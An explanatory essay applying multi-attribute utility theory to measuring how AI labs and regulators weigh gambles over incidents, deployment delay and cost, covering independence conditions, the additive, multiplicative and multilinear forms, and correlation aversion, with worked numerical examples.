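# Measuring the Risk Preferences of AI Labs and Regulators over Safety and Capability Outcomes

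## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Multi-attribute utility theory is a branch of decision analysis that deals with choices whose results are uncertain and matter in more than one respect. It offers a way to measure how an AI developer (a "lab") or a regulator regards gambles over safety, delay and cost. Most decisions about AI safety are such gambles. An investment in safety changes how much harm occurs, how long a system stays out of use and how much the work costs, and nobody knows the exact results beforehand.

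Suppose a lab has to choose between two safety programmes of equal cost. Programme A is certain to lead to one serious incident and a four-month delay. Programme B causes no delay, but it carries an even chance of either no serious incidents or seven. Across all the options the lab might consider, incidents range from 0 to 10 and delay from 0 to 12 months. B leads to 3.5 incidents on average, so choosing A means 2.5 fewer incidents on average and four more months of delay. Two managers who agree on these figures might still choose differently. One might refuse B because seven incidents would be ruinous, and the other might take it because half the time it gives the best result on both counts. A measurement of risk attitude is meant to capture this difference between them.

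### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

Attributes are the dimensions on which the lab judges an outcome, here the number of incidents and the months of delay. An outcome consists of one level for each attribute, so A's outcome is (1 incident, 4 months), and B's is either (0, 0) or (7, 0). A lottery is an option whose possible outcomes and their probabilities are stated, as B's are. Ha and Haddawy (1997) call a lottery a "prospect" in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*.

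When outcomes are certain, a ranking is enough to choose between them. A value function assigns numbers that reproduce the ranking, but any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, so the gaps between them need not mean anything. When outcomes are uncertain, the size of the gaps matters. *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three cancer drugs that work in 50%, 75% and 100% of patients. Everyone ranks them the same way, but anyone who has to gamble between them also needs to know whether going from 50% to 75% is worth as much as going from 75% to 100%, which the percentages alone do not show.

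John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved the problem by starting from preferences between lotteries. They assumed four things about the person choosing:

- The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- The preferences do not run in circles (transitivity).
- No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it spoils every gamble (continuity).
- Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference (independence).

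Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the probability-weighted average of those numbers ranks lotteries as the person does. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, but the function is otherwise fixed. The third condition is a substantive assumption in this field, because someone who holds that no benefit could justify any chance of human extinction, however small, rejects it. No ordinary utility function represents that view.

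In the example, let the best outcome (0, 0) have utility 1 and the worst (10, 12) utility 0. Then

expected utility of B = ½ · u(0, 0) + ½ · u(7, 0) = ½ + ½ · u(7, 0),

and the lab should choose A if u(1, 4) is larger than that. The whole decision comes down to two numbers, which an analyst can obtain from a structured interview.

### Risk aversion on one attribute

The simplest risk attitude concerns a single attribute with the others held fixed. *Methods for elicitation of risk preferences and perceptions* (Dulam, Gore and Helgeson, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates it with a ticket that has an equal chance of paying $100 or nothing. A risk-neutral person would pay up to $50 for it, the average payout. A slightly risk-averse person might stop at $45 and a very risk-averse one at $25, while a risk-seeking person would go above $50. The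 most each person would pay is their certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount they value as much as the ticket.

With the delay fixed at zero, we can ask what certain number of incidents would be as bad as B's coin toss between none and seven. A risk-averse person would name a number above the average of 3.5, because they would accept some extra harm on average to avoid the chance of seven. For a good outcome, the number would instead be below the average. Three simple curves, each running from 1 at no incidents to 0 at ten, show how much the number depends on the curve's shape.

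| Utility of x incidents | Utility of 7 | Expected utility of the coin toss | Certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − (x/10)² | 0.51 | 0.755 | 4.95 incidents | risk-averse |
| 1 − x/10 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 3.5 incidents | risk-neutral |
| 1 − √(x/10) | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.75 incidents | risk-seeking |

On the first curve, each incident adds more loss than the one before. On the third, the first incident adds the most loss, nearly a third of the total from ten incidents. A lab might have a curve like this if its reputation depends on never having had an incident.

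An analyst can also build in a risk attitude without asking anyone. Hall and colleagues found this in an existing method for choosing cancer doses, in which clinicians score the four possible results for a patient (the drug works or not, with or without serious side effects). For any fixed rate of side effects, the method values a drug known to work in 75% of patients the same as an even chance of one that works in 100% or one that works in 50%. The formula makes the method risk-neutral about effectiveness, whatever scores the clinicians give.

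### Why the probability of a catastrophe is not an attribute

The probability of catastrophe is part of the lottery, although discussions of AI safety often list it with cost and delay as an attribute of outcomes. As Ha and Haddawy put it, "the utility function is defined over outcomes alone", and probabilities come in only when one averages the utilities.

Treating it as an attribute leads to a contradiction. Hold everything else fixed and let p be the chance of catastrophe. Expected utility is then

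u(no catastrophe) − p · [u(no catastrophe) − u(catastrophe)],

a straight line in p. Cutting the chance from 10% to 5% is worth precisely as much as cutting it from 5% to zero, for the cautious and the bold alike. Now suppose an interviewer treats p as an attribute and draws a bent curve for it, so that the lab appears to prefer a programme with a 5% chance of catastrophe to a coin toss between a 0% programme and a 10% programme. The coin toss also gives a 5% chance of catastrophe. The two options are the same lottery, and the curve has given them different utilities. Plenty of people do feel that getting all the way to zero is worth something extra. That is evidence that they depart from the theory, and a curve over p would only hide it.

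Some quantities that look like probabilities are valid attributes. In Hall and colleagues' dose-finding problem, the attributes are the rates at which patients in a whole population respond to the drug and suffer serious side effects. A side-effect rate of 40% means that about 40 in every 100 patients are harmed. This is an outcome, and it is uncertain when the trial begins. The share of a deployed model's conversations that contain dangerous instructions would also qualify. A workable test is whether someone could in principle observe the quantity after everything has happened. The chance of a single catastrophe fails this test, because afterwards someone could observe only whether the catastrophe occurred.

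### Beliefs, trade-offs, risk attitudes and acceptable-risk levels

A lab's choice between A and B reflects what it believes, what it would trade and how it regards gambles, and these are easy to mistake for one another. Take a lab with the first curve in the table, for which B is as bad as 4.95 sure incidents without delay. Suppose it also regards A's outcome, one incident and four months, as exactly as good as four incidents and no delay. It chooses A. There are three separate ways to make it choose B:

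- **Its belief changes.** It comes to think the chance of seven incidents is one in five. The certainty equivalent of B falls to 3.13 incidents, below four.
- **Its trade-off changes.** Delay becomes more painful, so that A is only as good as six incidents with no delay. B, at 4.95, is now better.
- **Its risk attitude changes.** It becomes risk-neutral, and B is as bad as 3.5 incidents.

An outsider who sees only that the lab picked B cannot tell which of these happened. This is the main reason measuring risk attitude takes more than watching what labs do.

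Researchers have mostly asked people about beliefs or trade-offs concerning AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions. Its 272 participants judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, but an expert who believes this could have any risk attitude. Dulam and colleagues call this kind of judgement "risk perception" and note that it shifts with new information, while preferences are steadier. (They also reserve "risk attitude" for a general disposition and use "risk preference" for choices between particular gambles. Here "risk attitude" covers such choices.) *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked citizens to evaluate hypothetical regulations and found that they generally put safety ahead of innovation, but this shows a priority between two goals, since the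 question involved no gamble.

The word "risk" is also confusing because safety engineers use it to mean the severity of harm combined with its likelihood, while economists use it for any uncertainty, good or bad. A lab may spend heavily to reduce risk in the engineer's sense because it thinks incidents are very bad, and still be risk-neutral in the economist's sense.

An acceptable-risk level, by contrast, is a limit that an organisation commits not to exceed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two established examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". AI labs mostly state their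 limits in terms of model capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the acceptance criteria in one frontier safety framework "vague and discretionary".

A limit only sorts options into permitted and forbidden. Suppose the lab's rule allows at most a 10% chance of five or more incidents. The rule forbids B, and would still forbid B if A's delay were twelve months instead of four. It does not rank two programmes that both pass. We also can't infer a lab's risk attitude from its limit, since a risk-neutral lab might adopt the same rule because a regulator demanded it.

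Analysts disagree about whether a good utility function makes such limits unnecessary. Dose-finding trials commonly start by excluding some doses, such as those that seem to work in fewer than 50% of patients or to cause serious side effects in more than 40%, and then look for the best of the rest. Hall and colleagues regard these exclusions as ad hoc fixes for scoring outcomes too simply, and they propose building the ethical concern into the utility function instead. In their simulations, this was better at finding the right dose when the candidates lay near the limits. They call the result a proof of concept, and it depends on eliciting the utility function well. Nobody has done that for AI, so the case for a hard limit is stronger there.

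### Two meanings of "aggregate" risk attitude

A lab's "aggregate" risk attitude may mean two things. One is the overall risk attitude of a single decision-maker towards gambles in which incidents, delay and cost all vary. Separate curves for incidents and for delay do not determine this attitude, because a person may care whether the bad results occur together. The other is the organisational risk attitude, which is attributed to the lab or regulator as a whole even though its members differ.

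The second is harder to define. If one director considers B equal to 4.95 sure incidents and another considers it equal to 1.75, the board has no certainty equivalent until somebody decides how to combine the two figures, and averaging is only one option. Dulam and colleagues, writing about communities preparing for disasters, conclude that current methods are "insufficient in deriving accurate group risk preferences from individual data". The same difficulty arises with a company board or a regulatory agency.

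### Who would use the measurement, and how much of it exists

The most obvious user of these measurements is a lab deciding how long to hold back a model. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a lab that can give a new system to cyber defenders before the public gets it. For the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that the best head start is 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days. This result depends on what a week of delay costs the lab, which "cannot be grounded in public data". They try costs from zero to half the weekly damage of a fully exposed attack, and report the 168 days for a cost of one-twentieth of that damage. The best head start shrinks as the cost rises. They lack a figure for how the lab trades delay against harm. Their model also omits the lab's attitude to risk, because it defines the lab's payoff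 as the expected welfare of defenders minus the cost of waiting.

Regulators and the researchers who advise them face a similar gap. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four ways of releasing a model, from controlled access to freely downloadable weights, but leaves others to supply the social value of catastrophic outcomes. He assumes that harm grows more than proportionally with attackers' lead over defenders. That curve could describe the physical damage or how much worse a regulator considers large damage to be, but only the second is a risk attitude. He models a private lab's objective as profit minus a share of the harm, but does not specify the share.

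*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that firms maximise profit and leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment in safety, but that a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the AI provider out of the market. A regulator setting that minimum would face a gamble over two attributes, because it would have to weigh fewer accidents against a chance of losing the product.

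As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full multi-attribute utility function elicited from an AI lab or regulator. Ziosi and colleagues describe the suitability of formal decision methods for frontier AI as "largely untested" and list the choice of a method for trading off competing objectives among the field's open problems. *Utility Engineering* (2025) is the closest in name, but it elicits utility functions from AI models, and a language model's preferences are not evidence about the company that built it. The methods for measuring risk attitudes, and nearly all the evidence on how well they work, come from other fields such as medicine, finance and disaster planning.

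## Theory: when attributes can be measured one at a time

The choice between programmes A and B depended on two utilities, and an interviewer could ask for each of them directly. Abbas (2010) describes the procedure in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*. The interviewer asks the lab to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then adjusts the odds until the lab is indifferent. The probability of the best outcome at that point is the utility of the certain outcome. This works for a handful of outcomes but, as Abbas notes, becomes tedious for many.

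The number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If the lab also cares about cost, and an analyst describes incidents, delay and cost at five levels each, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 outcomes. The best and worst have utilities of 1 and 0 by convention, so 123 questions remain. Real problems can have far more attributes. Keeney (1975), in *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, assessed a utility function over eleven, including deaths, sulphur dioxide pollution and radioactive waste. Five levels of each would make almost 49 million outcomes.

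Instead of asking 49 million questions, decision analysts look for regularities in the person's preferences, called independence conditions. For example, if a lab's preferences among gambles on incidents don't depend on the delay or the cost, a single curve for incidents applies to all 25 combinations of delay and cost.

### Testing for independence

Preferential independence concerns outcomes that are certain to occur. Incidents and delay, as a pair, are preferentially independent of cost if the lab's ranking of their combinations does not depend on the cost. The lab in the example found one incident with four months of delay and four incidents with no delay equally good. Suppose it gave that answer for a programme costing $10 million, and the interviewer asks whether the answer would be the same at $200 million. A lab that would run short of cash at the higher cost might say no, because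 it could no longer wait four months for revenue. Its trade-off between incidents and delay would then depend on cost, so preferential independence would fail.

Incidents are utility independent of delay if the lab's preferences between gambles on incidents do not depend on the delay. With no delay, the lab regarded a coin toss between zero and seven incidents as just as bad as 4.95 sure incidents. The interviewer repeats the question with a twelve-month delay, then tries a few other gambles. If the answers stay the same, incidents pass the test. They fail if the lab now answers three, for example. It might do so because, after a year without a product, it needs a launch with no incidents to survive and would take a big risk to get one.

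That lab still prefers fewer incidents at every delay, so incidents are preferentially independent of delay but not utility independent of it. Utility independence, however, always implies preferential independence. Keeney (1976) points out in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* that a sure outcome is a gamble with only one possible result, so whatever holds for all gambles also holds for sure outcomes. Incidents can also be utility independent of delay without delay being utility independent of incidents, so the interviewer has to test separately whether the lab ranks gambles on delay the same way with few incidents as with many.

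Additive independence is stricter still. The interviewer offers two coin tosses:

- no incidents and no delay, or ten incidents and twelve months;
- no incidents and twelve months, or ten incidents and no delay.

Both tosses give an even chance of zero or ten incidents and an even chance of zero or twelve months. They differ only in whether the bad results occur together. Additive independence requires the lab to be indifferent between them, and between every similar pair at other levels. Fishburn (1977), in *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories*, reports that he and Robert Pollak each worked out the consequences of this condition in the 1960s, and that coin tosses are enough to test it.

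The reason takes one line of algebra. Write x for incidents, y for delay, and x⁰ and y⁰ for their worst levels, with u(x⁰, y⁰) = 0. Indifference between a toss for (x, y) or (x⁰, y⁰) and a toss for (x, y⁰) or (x⁰, y) means that

u(x, y) = u(x, y⁰) + u(x⁰, y).

The utility of any outcome is then a sum of one term for incidents and one for delay.

### The additive, multiplicative and multilinear forms

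Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the curves for incidents, delay and cost, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. Let k₁, k₂ and k₃ be the scaling constants, where k₁, for example, is the utility of having no incidents while delay and cost are at their worst. The standard source for the functions that combine these curves is the book that Raiffa and Keeney (1975) first circulated as the manuscript *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

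Under additive independence the function is a weighted sum:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃, with k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 1.

Suppose the lab considers only incidents and delay, with utility 1 − (x/10)² for incidents and a straight-line utility for delay. If its preferences are additive, its indifference between (1 incident, 4 months) and (4 incidents, 0 months) gives weights of k₁ ≈ 0.69 on incidents and k₂ ≈ 0.31 on delay. Programme A then has a utility of 0.89, and programme B has an expected utility of 0.83.

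The multiplicative form adds an interaction constant, K:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)(1 + Kk₃u₃).

With two attributes this multiplies out to u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂. The last term allows an improvement on one attribute to be worth more, or less, when the other is good. K follows from the scaling constants. When every attribute is at its best, u and all the curves equal 1, so

1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂)(1 + Kk₃).

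K = 0 always solves this equation, but the analyst needs the nonzero solution above −1. With constants of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the equation reduces to 0.01K² + 0.17K − 0.2 = 0, which gives K ≈ 1.10 (the other root, about −18.1, is below −1). Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives the general rule. If the scaling constants sum to less than 1, K is positive; if they sum to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0; and if they sum to exactly 1, the function is additive. The sign of K also shows how the lab regards gambles in which good or bad results come together.

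The multilinear form gives every combination of attributes its own constant:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

The multiplicative form requires k₁₂ = Kk₁k₂, k₂₃ = Kk₂k₃, and so on, so all pairs of attributes interact in the same direction. This could be wrong for an AI lab. High cost might make a delay hurt more, since both drain the lab's cash, while a long delay might make incidents hurt less, since the public could see that the lab had been careful. These interactions have opposite signs, so only the multilinear form can represent both.

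The table shows the number of questions needed when each attribute has five levels. Each curve takes three questions, because its ends are already set at 0 and 1, and the remaining questions determine the constants. Testing the conditions requires additional questions.

| What the lab's preferences satisfy | Form | Questions, 3 attributes | Questions, 11 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Any | 123 | 48,828,123 |
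| Each attribute is utility independent of the others | Multilinear | 15 | 2,079 |
| Every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest | Multiplicative | 12 | 44 |
| Additive independence | Additive | 11 | 43 |

The additive form requires only one fewer question than the multiplicative form, so there is little reason to assume it without testing. Ha and Haddawy (2013), however, observe in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* that analysts usually abandon the multilinear form beyond three attributes. Their impression is that analysts often use the simpler forms even when the evidence suggests that the conditions for those forms fail.

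Even when a lab can measure attributes one at a time, it cannot always compare programmes that way. Ha and Haddawy show this with the utility function u₁u₂, where each attribute is scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The first plan scores 1 on one attribute and 0 on the other, with an even chance of either order. The second plan has a one-in-four chance of each of those results and otherwise scores 1/3 on both attributes. The first plan is better on each attribute, with an average of 1/2 against 5/12. Yet its overall expected utility is zero, because one attribute is always at its worst, while the second plan's is 1/18. A plan that is better on every attribute is guaranteed to be better overall only if the utility function is additive or the attributes vary independently of one another.

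### Why the multiplicative form follows

Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, proves the result for two attributes in a few steps. If incidents are utility independent of delay, then changing the delay can only stretch or shift the curve for incidents, because any other change would alter the lab's preferences between gambles. So

u(x, y) = f(y) · u(x, y⁰) + g(y), with f(y) > 0.

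Setting incidents to their worst level shows that g(y) = u(x⁰, y), since u(x⁰, y⁰) = 0. Delay is also utility independent of incidents, and the same argument with the attributes swapped gives a second expression for the same utility:

u(x, y) = h(x) · u(x⁰, y) + u(x, y⁰).

Equating the two and rearranging,

[f(y) − 1] / u(x⁰, y) = [h(x) − 1] / u(x, y⁰).

The left side can change only with delay and the right side only with incidents. They are always equal, so both must be a constant, K. That makes h(x) = 1 + K · u(x, y⁰), and substituting this into the second expression gives

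u(x, y) = u(x, y⁰) + u(x⁰, y) + K · u(x, y⁰) · u(x⁰, y).

Since u(x, y⁰) = k₁u₁ and u(x⁰, y) = k₂u₂, this is the two-attribute multiplicative form, or the additive form if K = 0.

The proof also works when one of the attributes is a bundle, such as delay and cost together. An analyst with three attributes can first separate incidents from the other two, then separate delay from cost. This requires both the single attributes and the bundles to be utility independent, a condition known as mutual utility independence.

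With three attributes there are six groups to check, but Keeney showed in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) that it is enough to test as many assumptions as there are attributes. For the lab, these could be that incidents and delay are preferentially independent of cost, that incidents and cost are preferentially independent of delay, and that incidents are utility independent of delay and cost. Each test involves only a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one. Keeney later found that two assumptions are enough for three attributes. If incidents and delay together are utility independent of cost, and delay and cost together are utility independent of incidents, all six conditions follow. But both tests use gambles in which two attributes vary at once, which people probably find harder to judge.

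People sometimes pass these tests. Keeney describes a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital. Her two attributes were the share of requested blood that was out of stock and the share that expired unused. Her answers satisfied utility independence, and he judged that the resulting function represented her preferences reasonably well. He also recounts a study of twenty US Air Force pilots who judged the safety of landings with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers fitted a multilinear function for each pilot, compared it with the pilot's choices in forty pairs of situations, and considered the match satisfactory. But these were choices between sure outcomes, so the comparison did not test whether the functions captured the pilots' attitudes to gambles.

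*Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971), in which Keeney introduced utility independence, already discussed using the simple forms as approximations when the conditions don't hold exactly. This is reasonable when a certainty equivalent falls from 4.95 incidents to 4.7 as the delay grows, but not when the preference changes direction.

### Capability and safety as attributes

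An AI lab asked for its attributes might well name capability and safety. More capability is good if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, more capability means more harm. Suppose the lab assigns these utilities, with the zero marking a system too weak to do much good or harm:

| | Safe system | Unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | 1 | −1 |
| Low capability | 0 | 0 |

Now the lab chooses between two gambles, one with an 80% chance of high capability and one with a 20% chance, and both with low capability otherwise. If the system is safe, the expected utilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the lab takes the first gamble. If it is unsafe, they are −0.8 and −0.2, so the lab takes the second. Its preference reverses with the level of safety, so capability is not utility independent of safety, or even preferentially independent of it.

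The proof above requires f to be positive. Its starting point is the worst level, which here is an unsafe system. Moving from there to a safe system turns the capability curve upside down, so f would have to be −1 for a safe system. Ha and Haddawy make the same point about the multilinear form, which guarantees utility independence only if the total coefficient on each attribute's curve stays at or above zero at every level of the other attributes.

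Utility independence allows a utility curve that rises and then falls, provided the curve has the same shape whatever the levels of the other attributes. *A Method for Integrating Utility Analysis into an Expert System* (Thurston and Tian, 2013), which uses the multiplicative form to choose materials for car bumpers, states a stricter rule that more of an attribute must always be better. Abbas gives the example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, where more peanut butter is better only up to a point. This example violates utility independence because the best amount of peanut butter depends on the amount of jelly.

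An interviewer who overlooks the reversal can give dangerous advice. The scaling constant for capability is the utility of high capability with safety at its worst, which is −1 in the table. The standard interview question asks for a probability, which can't be negative, so the interviewer might record zero instead. Under the resulting utility function, a powerful unsafe system is no worse than a weak one, so high capability looks better than low at any chance of safety above zero. By the lab's real preferences, a powerful system with a chance q of being safe has an expected utility of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so the lab should prefer it to a weak one only if it is more likely than not to be safe.

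### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to choose different attributes. Abbas distinguishes things that people value directly from things that matter only through something else. For example, a house buyer normally cares about maintenance only as part of the total cost. The interviewer can ask a lab whether it would care which of two systems was more capable if both led to the same harm, delay and cost. If not, capability and safety belong in the forecast of each programme's results, and the utility function needs only harm, delay and cost.

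This makes the interview easier but the forecasting harder, because someone has to estimate how a system's capability and safety translate into incidents. It also fails if the lab values capability for its own sake, for instance because it takes pride in having the most capable model. The harm from a month of delay can also depend on capability, since a month without a system that discovers drugs is worse than a month without a slightly better chatbot. The benefits lost during the delay would therefore be a better attribute than the number of months.

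The new attributes also need testing. Utility independence requires the lab to care about delay in the same way at every level of harm, but if the worst level is human extinction, the length of a delay makes no difference at that level. An analyst could restrict the range to disasters that humanity survives, but that would leave out the outcome that worries many people most.

Fishburn and Keeney offered a weaker condition in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (1975). It allows preferences over gambles on one attribute to stay the same, reverse completely or become indifference as the other attributes change. The capability table satisfies this condition, as do the preferences of a person who doesn't care about delay if extinction occurs. The resulting utility functions can still combine separate curves for each attribute, but some constants may be negative, and the usual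 probability questions need rewording to find them.

The reversal has to be exact, however. Suppose that, for a safe system, the lab values a coin toss between no capability and full capability the same as 25% of full capability for certain. Under generalised utility independence, when the system is unsafe, the toss must be exactly as bad as that same 25%. A lab that considers an unsafe system troublesome at half capability and catastrophic at full capability would consider the toss as bad as a certain level well above 50%, so it fails even this weaker condition.

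Fishburn and Keeney also found that if utility has no upper or lower bound, their functions must either reverse some preferences or be additive. This matters to anyone who regards the possible benefits and harms of AI as boundless, but the problem does not arise with a fixed range, such as zero to ten incidents.

The remaining option is to model the cases separately, with one utility function for safe systems and another for unsafe ones. Keeney suggests using different functions for different regions when no single one fits. This handles any reversal, exact or not, but roughly doubles the length of the interview. With three other attributes at five levels each, two multiplicative functions take 24 questions, plus two more to put them on a common scale. The analyst also has to decide where "safe" ends, and the lab's modeled utility may jump at that cutoff only because the analyst put it there.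 Fishburn describes more flexible conditions that allow the attitude to gambles on one attribute to change with the others, but they require more complicated functions.

Separate utility functions make most sense where the cases are distinct, as survival and extinction are. For most choices between safety programmes, harm, delay and cost are better attributes to start with, because a lab can later compare its forecast of incidents with what happened, but can't check the utilities it gave to "capability" and "safety" in the same way.

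## Theory: risk aversion over several attributes at once

The two coin tosses that test additive independence also show a lab's attitude to risk. The all-or-nothing toss gives either the best result on both incidents and delay or the worst on both, while the mixed toss always gives the best result on one and the worst on the other. A lab is correlation-averse if it prefers the mixed toss and correlation-loving if it prefers the all-or-nothing toss.

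Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, introduced correlation aversion as a kind of risk aversion that exists only when there is more than one attribute. Write x⁺ and x⁻ for a better and a worse number of incidents, and y⁺ and y⁻ for a better and a worse delay. A lab is correlation-averse if, for every such pair of levels,

u(x⁺, y⁻) + u(x⁻, y⁺) ≥ u(x⁺, y⁺) + u(x⁻, y⁻).

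For a smooth utility function, this is equivalent to ∂²u/∂x∂y ≤ 0, a condition that *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes from Richard. An improvement on one attribute is then worth less when the other attribute is already good.

### The sign of K and the safety budget

In the two-attribute multiplicative form, the cross-derivative is K · k₁k₂ · u₁′(x) · u₂′(y). Utility falls as incidents and delay grow, so both slopes are negative, their product is positive, and the cross-derivative has the same sign as K. A negative K means correlation aversion. This is consistent with Richard's finding that only the "negative multiplicative form" has this kind of risk aversion, and that the additive form does not.

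An established company can tolerate one bad result, since customers will stay through a delay if its record is clean, and revenue from an early launch can pay for repairs. A start-up needs a launch that is both clean and on time. With two attributes, K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / k₁k₂.

| | Established company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of no incidents, 12 months (k₁) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Utility of 10 incidents, no delay (k₂) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
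| K | −0.57 | 3 |
| Expected utility of the mixed toss | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Expected utility of the all-or-nothing toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attitude | correlation-averse | correlation-loving |

Suppose the company and the start-up each face an even chance of a twelve-month delay that they can't influence. Each also expects ten incidents and has an emergency safety budget that could prevent all ten, but it must decide beforehand whether to reserve the budget for a late launch or an on-time one. For the company, preventing the incidents adds 0.7 to utility if the launch is late and 0.5 if it is on time, so it should reserve the budget for a late launch. For the start-up, the gains are 0.5 and 0.8, so it should reserve the budget for an on-time launch.

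The company and the start-up would also disagree about paying to separate risks that have a common cause. For instance, the theft of a model might cause both incidents and a long delay. If the all-or-nothing toss describes that situation, making incidents and delay independent raises the company's expected utility from 0.50 to 0.55. The company should value this as much as a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of the best outcome. The start-up's expected utility would fall to 0.425, because independence makes it less likely that everything goes well. Correlation aversion therefore affects where safety money is most useful. The size of the total safety budget also depends on how much the lab cares about incidents.

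### Why correlation aversion is separate from risk aversion on each attribute

The calculation in the table doesn't depend on the shape of the curves for incidents and delay, because every outcome in the table lies at one end of each curve. The company could be risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking about incidents alone and would still prefer the mixed toss.

Wu and colleagues give the example u(x, y) = x + y − (xy)^¼, where x and y are both good things. Someone with this utility function is correlation-averse, because its cross-derivative is negative, but risk-seeking about each attribute alone, because the utility curve for each one bends upwards. Risk aversion and a downward-bending curve always go together when there is a single attribute, but not necessarily when there are several.

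Peter and Rey (2022) note in *The many faces of multivariate risk-taking* that economists often assume the opposite combination, in which people are risk-averse about wealth and about health but correlation-loving across the two. One reason is that people enjoy money more in good health. An interviewer therefore has to ask about correlation separately. An early experiment by von Winterfeldt, described in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016), also found that risk aversion over single attributes was unrelated to correlation aversion.

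### When some attributes are bad

Most textbook definitions concern good things such as wealth and health, whereas incidents and delay are bad. Peter and Rey define correlation aversion as a preference for spreading harms across the two branches of a toss. A harm is a reduction in a good attribute or an increase in a bad one. The sign of the cross-derivative then depends on the pair:

- Two good attributes: negative or zero.
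- Two bad attributes: negative or zero.
- One good and one bad attribute: positive or zero.

The third case could easily arise in AI regulation. Suppose a regulator judges a model by the benefits it brings and the number of incidents it causes. A correlation-averse regulator would prefer a coin toss between large benefits with many incidents and small benefits with few incidents to one between the best result on both attributes and the worst on both. The cross-derivative of utility with respect to benefits and incidents is then positive, so an analyst who used the rule for wealth and health would wrongly call this regulator correlation-loving. Scoring every attribute from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, as the curves in the multiplicative form do, avoids this error.

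Peter and Rey also deal with more complicated preferences, such as cross-prudence. A cross-prudent lab would rather face an additional gamble on incidents when the launch is on time than when it is late. The derivative condition for this preference changes sign when both attributes are bad instead of good, although the condition for correlation aversion does not. It is safer to ask people about the gambles themselves and work out the signs afterwards.

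### Comparing one decision-maker with another

It is hard to tell whether a regulator is more risk-averse than a lab when the two rank sure outcomes differently. For example, each might be offered a choice between a sure outcome of ten incidents with no delay and a coin toss. Heads gives that same outcome, and tails gives no incidents but a twelve-month delay. Anyone who thinks the delay is worse than the incidents will take the sure outcome, and anyone who thinks the opposite will take the toss. If the lab refuses the toss and the regulator accepts it, we learn only how each ranks the two possible outcomes.

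Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman responded to this problem in 1974 by comparing only people who share the same ranking of sure outcomes. An analyst can then replace each outcome with a single number for its place in that ranking. The lab in the running example regarded one incident and four months of delay as equal to four incidents and no delay. If the regulator agrees with this and every similar trade-off, the analyst can convert a gamble over incidents and delay into a gamble over equivalent incidents, and the theory for one attribute applies again. The regulator is more risk-averse than the lab if its utility function is a concave (downward-bending) transformation of the lab's.

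A real lab and its regulator will probably disagree about how bad delay is. *Aversion to Income Risk in the Presence of Multivariate Risk* (Finkelshtain and Chalfant, 1991) explains that Edi Karni extended the comparison of risk aversion to people who rank outcomes differently. He measured how much each would give up, in a chosen direction, to avoid a risk. One such direction is money at fixed prices. The result depends on the direction chosen, so a regulator could be more risk-averse than a lab when the analyst measures in dollars but less so in months of delay.

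James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin drew another distinction, between how strongly a person prefers one sure outcome to another and how that person feels about gambling. The interviewer first asks questions that don't mention gambles, such as whether going from ten incidents to five is a bigger improvement than going from five to none. The answers give a value function v that measures strength of preference. The interviewer then uses gambles to elicit the utility function u. Dyer and Sarin call the person's "relative risk attitude" risk-averse if u is a concave function of v.

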